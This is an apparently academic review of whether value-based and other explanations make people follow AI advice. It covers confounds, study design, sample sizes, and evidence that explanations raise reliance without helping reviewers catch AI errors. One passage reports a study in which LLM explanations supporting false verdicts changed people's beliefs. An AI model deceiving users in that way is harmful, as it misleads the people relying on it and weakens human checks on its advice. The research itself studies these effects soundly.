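On controversial topics, the humorous tone changed people's agreement by a different amount than the neutral, formal and authoritative tones did, and those three did not differ significantly from one another. Value-based explanations seldom contain jokes, so this is weak evidence that ordinary differences in warmth or formality would matter much.

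But the average can hide opposite reactions. For films, older people tended to raise their ratings when the tone became formal (a correlation of 0.31 with age) and lower them when it became romantic (−0.31). In the task on controversial topics, one participant thought the authoritative version sounded knowledgeable, and another found it arrogant.

The researchers meant to change only the tone, but this is hard to do, and some of the humorous texts also changed the content. The neutral text about one defendant gave the person's age, 51, and a short criminal record as reasons for a low risk. The humorous one added the claim that this person was "more into knitting than committing crimes".

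Stated confidence may matter more than warmth. The real explanations in the nutrition app included the system's certainty, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said the high certainty persuaded them. If the explanation is that turning down the job "will clearly" help the children and the bare recommendation is only to "consider turning it down", the difference in confidence could produce the whole effect. Researchers can use the same opening words in every version and have separate readers rate each text for warmth and confidence before the study. If they can't make two values sound alike, they can write both a warm and a brisk version for each.

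### When people already want the recommended option

Parents often already prefer the option that fits the values they rank high, so agreement with advice based on those values is high before anyone reads it. Suppose a chatbot advises 200 parents to turn down a promotion for their children's sake. Half rank benevolence first and half rank achievement first. In both groups, the advice persuades one in five of those who had planned to take the job. If more of the benevolence group had already planned to turn it down, that group will still agree with the advice more often.

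| | Benevolence first | Achievement first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to turn the job down | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Changed to turning it down | 6 of 30 | 12 of 60 |
| Agreement rate | 76% | 52% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 20% |

The value-matched explanation looks 24 points better on agreement rate alone, although matching made no difference to how easily anyone changed their mind. It looks worse when changed decisions are counted as a share of the whole group, at 6% against 12%, because fewer people in the matched group disagreed with the recommendation at first. In real data, too, the result depends on who is counted. For Hackenburg and colleagues' average condition, the persuasive effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed.

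The switch rate gives the right answer in this example but may not in practice. A parent who puts family first and still plans to take the promotion probably has a strong reason, such as a debt to pay off. The 30 such parents could be harder to persuade than the 60 on the other side, which would make the matched explanation look weaker than it is. People with settled views may also read less carefully. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of trust in AI answers, some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt sure of their own understanding.

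This problem arises from comparing different kinds of people. If researchers instead take parents with the same priorities and randomly assign them different reasons for the same recommendation, prior agreement should be about equal in both groups.

### The label on the advice

The word "AI" or "expert" can persuade people before they reach the reason. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which people trusted algorithms' recommendations without being told how the algorithms worked. In the reoffending task, many of the people who said the explanations had influenced them told Okoso and colleagues that they thought the AI knew more than they did. The placebo in the nutrition app relied on the same belief, since its only reason for recommending the salad was that an algorithm had chosen it.

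An AI label that every group sees can't by itself create a difference between them, but it can change how much a value appeal adds. If people follow nearly anything marked "AI" on a technical question, the recommendation alone will convince most of those who can be convinced, leaving few for a value appeal to persuade. On a personal question, the label might instead undermine the appeal. Some participants in the film study found it unnatural for an AI without emotions to promote a film, and a chatbot's remarks about a parent's love for their children could easily seem unnatural too.

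The direct tests are mildly reassuring. Krügel et al. and Landes et al. both changed the label from ChatGPT to a human or unspecified moral adviser, and the advice was about equally influential. The risk of confounding is greatest when the label changes along with the explanation, for instance if the bare recommendation comes from "the system" and the explained one from "your AI adviser". Using the same label for both removes that problem. To find out whether the effect of the value appeal depends on who makes it, researchers need to test each label with and without the appeal.

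### Guessing what the study is about

Participants look for clues about what researchers want. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about caring for others and then reads advice that mentions the same value may well work out the hypothesis. Participants who want to help the researchers will then follow the advice, which inflates the effect, while those who dislike the idea of an AI influencing them will resist, which reduces it. Nobody can tell from the results alone which group was larger.

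The tone experiments gave participants a strong clue about what was being tested. After the neutral explanations, the researchers asked participants how the explanations had affected their decisions, then had them judge the same items again with new wording. Everyone answered that question, including those who then read neutral text again, so the question alone can't explain the difference between tones. But a switch from neutral prose to jokes is easy to notice, and people who noticed it might have felt that they ought to react.

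Showing each person only one version and asking about influence at the end is safer. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, told participants that their study concerned giving advice and assessing language models. Participants learned only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data, that the researchers were interested in changes in values. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was testing would also have shown how many had guessed its purpose.

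### Values that move during the study

To match explanations to people's values, researchers have to measure those values first, and the measuring can influence the outcome. If Schwartz is right that values guide behaviour only when something activates them, answering a values questionnaire might make any later appeal to values more effective. The comparison between people who saw the explanation and people who didn't would still be fair, because both groups would have answered the questionnaire. But it would overstate the effect in ordinary use, where people don't complete a values questionnaire before asking a chatbot about a job.

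Measuring values after the decision is riskier still, because the decision can influence the answers and make matching appear to help even if it does nothing. Suppose a parent who cares equally about family and success reads that the promotion will bring them recognition, decides to take it, and fills in the questionnaire while still thinking about success. Achievement scores highest, and the researcher records a value-matched explanation that worked. If the parent had turned the job down, benevolence might have scored highest, and the researcher would have recorded a mismatched explanation that failed.

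Rahman and colleagues show that a conversation with an AI can change the scores. In their preregistered experiment, 200 American adults each gave written advice on three real dilemmas and answered a values questionnaire after each. One dilemma was whether to accept a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay where a partner wanted to live. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody had help with the first or third.

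The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Every conversation also began with the same set question, so that a model could not simply agree with whatever the participant was already inclined to say. The researchers split a 57-item questionnaire into three equivalent forms so that nobody saw the same item twice, and subtracted each person's average rating so that scores showed priorities. They then calculated

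personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10,

where the multipliers are the numbers of items on each form. A positive score means that a person puts their own interests and independence ahead of other people and social order.

| Model | Rise in personal focus after the conversation, beyond the control group's | In standard deviations |
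|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

All three differences were statistically significant but had almost vanished by the next dilemma, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement. People's unadjusted ratings of concern for others barely changed, so they seem to have given more weight to success without caring less about others.

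The shift in values is more certain than its cause. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the summary, and thinking about a career for longer might by itself make success seem more important. The control group's personal focus also rose slightly between questionnaires, and the researchers acknowledge that answering several of them may have drawn attention to values. They did not score which option people recommended in their advice, so the study does not show that anyone decided differently.

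Even a conversation that names no value can change which values people put first for a few minutes, so a study of value-based explanations needs to consider when it measures values. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reports that people move towards the considerations an AI raises. Advice that openly praises achievement could presumably have a larger effect. Researchers can prevent the advice from changing the values they measure, and the survey from changing how people respond to the advice, by measuring values several days earlier in what looks like an unrelated survey. They could also skip the survey for a randomly chosen group to check whether answering it affected people's responses to the advice.

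### Dropping people after they have read the advice

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but researchers can undo this by removing people later. They often have a good reason for removing someone, such as a failed attention check. But if the message affects who fails, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

Suppose 100 people get a bare recommendation and 100 get a value-based explanation, and the explanation has no effect. Half of each group agrees with the advice. In the explanation group, some people who disagree get annoyed by the mention of family values, skim the rest and fail the attention check.

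| | Bare recommendation | Value-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, of those assigned | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Dropped among those who agreed | 5 | 5 |
| Dropped among those who disagreed | 5 | 20 |
| Agreed, of those who remain | 45 of 90 (50%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |

The published result would be a gain of 10 percentage points, all of it due to the exclusions. Equal dropout would not have prevented this. If the bare group had also lost about 25 people, split evenly between those who agreed and those who disagreed, its agreement rate would still be 50%.

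The extreme cases show how much the missing people could matter. If everyone dropped from the explanation group had agreed, its agreement rate would be 70%, and if none had, it would be 45%. The same assumptions give a range of 45% to 55% for the bare group. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from −10 to +25 points, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting only "a gain of 10".

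Okoso and colleagues placed their attention check in the neutral explanation, which every group read, so failing it should not have depended on the assigned tone. But they also removed people for poor answers to open questions, two of which came after the tone had changed. In the reoffending task, 59 people remained in the neutral group and 35 in the casual one. If the five groups started out equal in size, differences this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so selective exclusion is possible but far from proven. The defence-budget study, which dropped 35% of its recruits, is more vulnerable to this problem.

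The best protection is to screen people before random assignment, when the message can't influence who passes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a writing test before assignment and turned away those who failed. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of those who passed still left before giving a final opinion, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers replaced each missing opinion with the one the person gave before the conversation, which assumes that the AI had not changed it, and their main results stayed much the same.

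## How can a study isolate the effect of the value appeal?

To isolate the effect of a value appeal, researchers need to compare two explanations that support the same recommendation, give the same facts at the same length, and differ only in whether they connect those facts to a value. None of the experiments described so far makes that comparison for advice in both directions. A study could make it by randomly giving each participant one of two recommendations and, independently, one of five explanations.

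### One dilemma, ten messages

Participants imagine being the parent with the promotion offer, and a chatbot advises them to take it or turn it down. A fifth of them see only the recommendation, while the rest also read one of the explanations below.

| Explanation | After "Turn it down." | After "Take it." |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | "Of the two options that you have described, this is the one that I am recommending. That is why my advice is this option and not the other." | The same text |
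| Facts | "You will be home by six each evening and free for the senior post next year. Both of these points appear in the descriptions of the two jobs." | "You will earn a fifth more each month and lead a new team of ten people. Both of these points appear in the descriptions of the two jobs." |
| Benevolence | The same first sentence, then "Being home in the evenings is how you look after your children." | The same first sentence, then "Earning that extra money now is how you look after your children." |
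| Achievement | The same first sentence, then "Being free for that post is how you get to the top." | The same first sentence, then "Leading a team that size is how you get to the top." |

Every explanation has 28 words. The two value versions give the same two facts, so the appeal to benevolence can't be more persuasive merely because people find evenings at home more appealing than a senior post. The dilemma should leave these facts out, because otherwise the facts version would only repeat what people had already read.

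The remaining difference is that the value sentence repeats one of the two facts, which may make that fact seem more important. A stricter facts version would also repeat the fact, but without the value, for example with "Being home in the evenings is one thing that this option offers."

### Which comparison answers which question

Suppose the study produced these results, which are invented:

| Explanation | Would take the job when advised to take it | Would take the job when advised to turn it down | Advice effect |
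|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Placebo | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| Facts | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Benevolence | 63% | 33% | 30 points |
| Achievement | 67% | 37% | 30 points |

Each question then has its own comparison:

| Question | Comparison of advice effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does any text help? | Placebo − none | +2 points |
| Does information help? | Facts − placebo | +6 points |
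| Does a value appeal help? | Average of the two value versions − facts | +2 points |
| Does the user's own value help? | Value-matched − value-mismatched | Depends on users' values |

A study that compared only the benevolence version with the bare recommendation would have found a 10-point gain and attributed all of it to the appeal to benevolence.

For the last comparison, researchers need to know which value each participant ranks higher. Suppose half rank benevolence higher and half rank achievement higher, and the advice effect is 34 points for matched appeals and 26 for mismatched ones. The average is still 30, only 2 points above the facts version. But the appeal added 6 points for people whose value it matched and subtracted 2 for everyone else, so values can matter even when the average effect is small.

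*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The model tailored its arguments to each person's answers on a moral values questionnaire. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The researchers acknowledge that, without a group that heard untailored arguments, they can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of a persuasive conversation. Persuasion was greater where the arguments fitted the person's values better, but participants helped shape those conversations, so the fit was not random.

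*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) comes closer to the design needed here. It kept the AI's recommendation, evidence and order of conversation the same, and independently varied the AI's style and whether the AI tailored its arguments to the user's circumstances. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, without a detectable change in any of seven ratings of the AI. The same method would work for arguments tailored to a person's values, which are distinct from their circumstances.

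### Checking the texts and the readers

Before the study, people who don't know its purpose should read each message and identify the recommended option, the facts and the value. They should also rate how warm, confident and believable it sounds. Argyle (2025) suggests using language models to write variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, which makes it easier to produce hundreds of texts. Language models are less reliable as the only judges of those texts. In the three-adviser study by Park and colleagues, a model and human readers rated how clearly the values differed between pairs of replies that recommended the same option. The model gave every pair at least 4 out of 5, while the human ratings averaged near the middle of the scale.

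Showing that the texts differ is also not enough. Halimeh and colleagues trained a program that sorted explanations into their four groups by wording, with 99% accuracy. A program could do equally well if the framed texts were only warmer or contained more facts.

Questions about what participants noticed need careful wording. Halimeh and colleagues asked people whether the explanations had sometimes cited sustainability. Those who had read nothing about it averaged 4.13 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint, compared with 5.83 to 5.95 in the other groups. People tend to agree with a plausible statement, so it would be better to have them pick the chatbot's reason from a list.

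Some participants will not have read the message closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI suggested what they already thought was right. A reading check can help measure how common this was, but the main analysis should include everyone who received a message, because excluding people afterwards can create a difference between groups.

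### How many people does it need?

The facts and value comparisons both ask whether an explanation changes the advice effect. With two explanations and two directions, that change combines four shares. Near 50%, each share has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*, where *n* is the number of people in each group, so

standard error of the change = √(4 × 0.25 / *n*) = 1/√*n*.

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. To detect a change of 10 points,

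0.10 = 2.80/√*n*, so *n* = (2.80/0.10)² = 784,

or 785 with less rounding. Four groups need 3,140 people, and all ten need 7,850. Halving the effect to 5 points quadruples these numbers.

The table shows the smallest true effect that earlier studies had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated in the same way.

| Study | People per group | What the study compared | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
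| Krügel and colleagues | About 160 | Advice effects with and without an argument | 19 points |
| Halimeh and colleagues | About 130 | Shares choosing a greener product | 17 points |
| Venerina and colleagues | 41 and 42 | Conformity scores | 0.61 standard deviations |
| Wise and colleagues | 115 and 122 | Changes in rating, Increase against neutral chatbot | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Crabtree and colleagues | 1,430 and 1,447 | Support for transgender rights | 0.10 standard deviations |

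When a recommendation already includes facts, adding a value appeal is likely to have a much smaller effect than most of these studies could reliably detect. Crabtree and colleagues had enough participants to detect small effects, but their study lacked the group needed to isolate the effect of matching.

The required sample size also depends on the comparison. Testing whether a value appeal adds anything requires about 590 people per group, because it averages two versions of the appeal. Testing whether the user's own value matters requires 785 if the two rankings are equally common, but about 1,860 if 88% of participants rank benevolence higher, which is close to the imbalance in Park and colleagues' sample. The few who rank achievement higher then provide half of the comparison, and their results are imprecise. Measuring values in a separate survey several days earlier also solves this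 problem, because researchers can then invite equal numbers of people with each ranking.

Asking participants for a first answer as well as a final one can reduce the number of participants needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the variance and cuts the number needed from 785 to about 400. However, participants may then stick to their first answer.

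### How many dilemmas does it need?

A study with thousands of people and one dilemma gives a precise answer about that dilemma. To say something about dilemmas in general, researchers have to treat the ones they use as a sample, as they do with people. If an explanation's contribution varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of τ, then for *K* dilemmas

variance of the estimate = τ²/*K* + 1/*n*,

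where *n* is now the number of answers in each group. More people reduce only the second part. Suppose τ is 10 points and the study has to detect an average contribution of 10 points:

| Dilemmas | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 8 | More than 40,000 |
| 20 | About 1,290 |
| 40 | About 980 |

Nobody has measured τ for value appeals. If it is smaller than assumed here, eight dilemmas would be more adequate, but the calculation still shows what a narrow set of dilemmas can miss. Park and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling participants but not dilemmas. The intervals therefore show how much the results might change with other people facing the same eight dilemmas, and would probably be wider if they also allowed for other dilemmas.

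Those eight dilemmas were also unusual among everyday conflicts. Park and colleagues began with 200 dilemmas and had two language models identify the values in conflict. One model found values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle in 57 dilemmas and the other in 49. Only 18 met every criterion, including that both models named the same two values and that reasonable people could disagree. Most of the others involved neighbouring values, such as care for one person and a family's security. The restriction to opposite values makes sense because it makes it easier to write clearly different explanations, but the results may not apply to the more common conflicts. At the same rate, finding 40 suitable dilemmas would require starting with about 440.

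Each person could answer eight of the 40, with advice in one direction on four and in the other direction on the other four. It is less clear whether one person should see several kinds of explanation. *From latent factors to language* (2025) points out that asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better, and it gave each group only one kind. Even without a direct comparison, a recommendation with no explanation may seem curt to someone who has just read three with explanations.

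A good compromise is to vary the direction within each person but keep the kind of explanation the same throughout. In one value group, the chatbot would always appeal to the value that the person ranks higher, and in the other, always to the one they rank lower. Reaching 980 answers in each direction would then take about 245 people per kind of explanation. If advice generally moves some people further than others, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the number rises to about 320. The whole study would need about 1,600 people, compared with 7,850 if each person answered only one question.

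### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result can mean that an explanation had no effect or that the study was too small to find one. An equivalence test can distinguish these two cases. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out a gain of 10 points or more and a loss of 10 points or more, each at the 5% level. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10.

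Applied to three earlier results, the test gives different answers:

| Result | Estimate | 90% interval | Within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument added to ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge | −11 points | About −22 to 0 | No |
| Plain mention of sustainability, against preference only | +3 points | About −7 to +13 | No |
| Full-match adviser, against decision-only adviser | +1.9 points | About −3 to +6.5 | Yes |

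The footbridge interval rules out a worthwhile benefit but allows a considerable loss, so we can conclude that arguments added nothing useful, but not that they made no difference. The adviser result passes the test, though it would fail with a margin of 5 points. Passing doesn't prove that people are indifferent to values, because human readers saw only a moderate difference between reasons like these, and a clearer contrast might have produced a larger effect.

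Halimeh and colleagues would have needed such a test to support their conclusion that the explanations worked equally well for coffee and hotels.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting a difference the size of the margin. If the true change in the advice effect is zero, a study with a margin of 10 points needs about 860 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With a margin of 5 points, it needs about 3,430 per group.

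### Real choices, a later answer and a fixed plan

Researchers can't offer thousands of participants a promotion, but they can create smaller conflicts between values in a paid session. For example, participants could choose whether to spend the last 15 minutes helping a beginner with a task or taking a skills test that earns a certificate. A chatbot could recommend either option and appeal to either value. The stakes are much lower than in a career decision, but participants experience the consequences of their choice. Using real choices for a few of the dilemmas would show whether hypothetical answers are a reasonable guide to what people actually do.

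The study should also include a delayed follow-up. When Crabtree and colleagues questioned people again after a week, the effects had shrunk substantially. A demanding treatment can also make groups less comparable. In the first session of their experiment, 12.2% of the people assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the others, probably because the conversation took more time and effort. Short messages of equal length should mostly avoid that problem. Some people will still miss the second session. If 70% return, researchers need to start with about 1,120 people per group to get 785 answers per group a week later.

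Researchers should publish their plan before collecting data. The plan should include the sample size, the exclusion rules, and a definition of each outcome. Wise and colleagues counted liberals who had not changed their rating as cases of backfire. Defining backfire in advance, for example as "moves at least one point away from the chatbot's position, more often than in the neutral group", would have ruled that out.

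The plan also has to name the main comparison. With four comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can reach almost 20%. Researchers can make the value comparison the main test and treat the others as secondary. Or they can test all four at a stricter 1.25% level, which raises the required sample from 785 to about 1,115 people per group.

### Did people decide well?

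The design so far measures persuasion, but it isn't enough to judge whether an explanation helped people make better decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how the experimenter scores each combination, and enough about the probabilities to judge which state is likely. The researchers can then calculate the best attainable score and compare participants' scores with it.

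Their example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed:

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If the probability of delay is *q*, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5*q* and not booking has −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is better when *q* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. Someone who books at a 30% risk has decided correctly even if the flight is late, so scoring them by the outcome would wrongly count their decision as a mistake.

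Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, and their framework applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition. Only seven scored people in the analysis by the same rule that determined their pay.

*Explanations are a Means to an End*, on which Hullman also worked, extends the approach to explanations. It compares the actual benefit of an explanation with the benefit that was possible:

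- **Theoretic value** is the best score attainable with all the information about each case, minus the best score attainable from the overall probabilities alone.
- **Human-complementary value** is the best score attainable with all the information, minus the best score attainable from people's unaided decisions.
- **Behavioural value** is people's average score with the explanation, minus their average score without it.

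Suppose half of all flights have a 10% risk of delay and half have a 50% risk. A traveller who knows only the overall risk of 30% should always book, which gives an average score of 0.05. A traveller who can tell the two kinds apart should book only the safer flights, which gives an average of 0.25. The theoretic value is the difference, 0.20. If an explanation raises people's actual average from 0.10 to 0.16, its behavioural value is 0.06, or 30% of the theoretic value.

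The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. A perfect reasoner could already work out anything in an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction, so the explanation can help only people who use that information imperfectly. Calculating the possible benefit first also shows whether a task is worth studying, since even an excellent explanation will help little if there is almost nothing to gain.

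The paper also reanalyses an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which highlights on random words served as something close to a placebo. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random highlights, readers would probably have credited the whole gain to the information in the real ones.

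### When no answer is correct

This method can't score the parent's decision, which has no correct answer. Hullman and colleagues say their framework does not apply when an experiment draws on the values participants themselves attach to an action. They also say a randomised experiment can still show that an AI changed decisions. The ten-message study could therefore show that an appeal to benevolence persuaded people, but not that it led them to choose better or worse.

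A parent who puts family first may still have good reasons to take the job, based on circumstances that a questionnaire doesn't capture. A study that counted a choice as good only if it fit the value the person ranks higher could therefore mark good choices as wrong.

Part of the advice can have a correct answer, such as whether the senior post opens next year. Researchers could ask participants how likely that is and score their forecasts. If an appeal to achievement made participants overestimate the chance, it would have distorted a belief as well as influenced a choice.

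Another option is to have participants decide for someone else whose priorities they know. Suppose a client gives 60 points to keeping their evenings free and 40 to becoming a manager. Turning the promotion down secures the evenings and scores 60. Taking it secures the 40 points, and also the 60 if the new job turns out not to involve late work. If the probability of late work is *q*, taking the job has an expected score of

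40 + 60 × (1 − *q*),

which is higher than 60 whenever *q* is below two-thirds. At a 50% risk, taking the job is worth 70 points and is the better choice, even though the client cares more about evenings. At an 80% risk it is worth 52, and turning it down is better.

Researchers could then have a chatbot recommend the better option in some cases and the worse one in others, with and without an appeal to the client's family. If the appeal made people follow good and bad recommendations equally often, it would have persuaded them without helping them judge the recommendations. The result would apply most directly to people who advise others, such as careers counsellors. A parent deciding for themselves has no such list of points and may discover what matters most to them only while deciding.

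## What do these effects mean for people who must check AI advice?

A careers counsellor who reviews an AI's recommendations for clients has to accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. An explanation helps with this only if it makes bad recommendations easier to spot. No published experiment seems to have tested whether value-based explanations do so. The existing evidence is about explanations in general and comes mostly from tasks with a correct answer. In several recent experiments, explanations made people follow an AI more often without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

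### More persuasive wording, same accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of an explanation affects how well people make decisions. In this preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. They saw some facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter got no explanation for the prediction, and the others read one in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

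Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). But people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect, though it was not statistically significant, and extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising as the wording became more persuasive. The exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme texts may have put readers off.

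Following a mostly accurate AI more often should improve accuracy, unless the extra agreement falls mainly on its mistakes. For a choice between two options,

change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*,

where *p* is the share of advice that is correct, *a* is the rise in how often people follow correct advice, and *b* is the rise in how often they follow wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a 3-point rise in following correct advice cancels out a 7-point rise in following wrong advice. An exploratory analysis suggests that something like this happened, because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

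The study can't rule out a small gain or loss in accuracy. With 80 people in each group and accuracy around 70%, it would have missed a true difference of 3 points about half the time. In the groups with no explanation or a neutral one, 49 of 160 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of 160 in the two persuasive groups. This matters because a reviewer who never beats the AI adds no accuracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

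The AI in that experiment argued for its own predictions, whether right or wrong. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that supported false verdicts. Its 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. False verdicts on headlines were more persuasive with an explanation than without one.

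Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Honest verdicts probably agreed more often with what people already believed, which would have left less room for their ratings to change. People also found explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, and this finding is more useful for reviewers. It suggests that people could notice some bad arguments about subjects they knew little about. But being a reflective thinker did not reliably protect people from the deceptive explanations.

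### Lay people and doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants made one decision with the AI's prediction on screen and one without it. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation from a language model. The table compares the group that saw only the prediction and confidence with the group that also saw the language model's explanation.

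| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and language-model explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points | +4.8 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points | −6.5 |
| All 12 photographs | +4.8 points | +7.7 points | +2.9 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for right and wrong predictions in describing the version published in *Nature Medicine* that August.

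The formula above reproduces the last figure, since 10/12 × 4.8 − 2/12 × 6.5 is 2.9. The explanations produced a larger average gain because the AI was usually right, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. If the AI had been right half the time and people had responded the same way, the explanations would have lowered accuracy by about a point. They would have had no net effect on accuracy if the AI had been right about 58% of the time.

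Average accuracy can be misleading when people's job is to check the AI. Across all types of explanation, participants who had the AI's help were right 75.8% of the time, while the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. A human check is worth having here only if it catches the AI's mistakes, and the language model's explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

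Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people trusted the language model's explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the gap was clearest for low-quality explanations. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university summary of the study, lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. "This is the caring choice" is also very generic, but whether vagueness makes appeals to values more convincing is untested.

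In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image of a skin condition. The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted them. But without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

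A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. Students were more likely than doctors to be right only when the AI was right. The language model's explanations also seemed to help doctors know when to doubt themselves. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Doctors may lose some of this protection if they see the AI's suggestion first. Among doctors who read the language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when the suggestion came first. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 doctors, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Among lay people, the same measure rose by an average of 8.4 points. Neither increase was significant.

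### Judgements that no fact can settle

A field experiment on innovation proposals is closer to advice about values, because the reviewers had to make subjective judgements. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to pass or fail 48 real entries to a global health contest. They randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or GPT-4's recommendations with its reasons.

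Some criteria were objective and could be settled with facts, while others were subjective and depended on personal judgement. Adding reasons made no significant difference on the objective criteria. On the subjective ones, screeners followed the recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. One significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that the effects differ, but the pattern makes sense because screeners can check a factual claim against the application, while a fluent opinion is harder to disprove.

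Experts and non-experts responded similarly, so expertise protected people less here than it seemed to in dermatology. The result also differs from that of the footbridge experiment, perhaps because the AI's reasons were harder to guess. A screener may not know why an AI would reject an unfamiliar health project.

Giving reasons made screeners agree with the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of 3,002 decisions. Screeners did better with either kind of AI advice than without any, but no better with reasons than with bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. Screeners who saw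 reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject entries, including ones that an independent expert panel wanted to advance.

Decisions counted as good if they matched the panel's view, which is itself a judgement. A screener who rejected a project the panel liked may have had a defensible view of what makes a project worth funding. The finding that reasons increased agreement does not depend on the panel.

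Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the advice came with reasons. Careful reading may help people catch errors, or people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more to look for grounds to reject it.

### When explanations do help

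Explanations are more useful when checking them is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's summary of a passage by reading the passage or by studying the AI's explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without studying the explanation.

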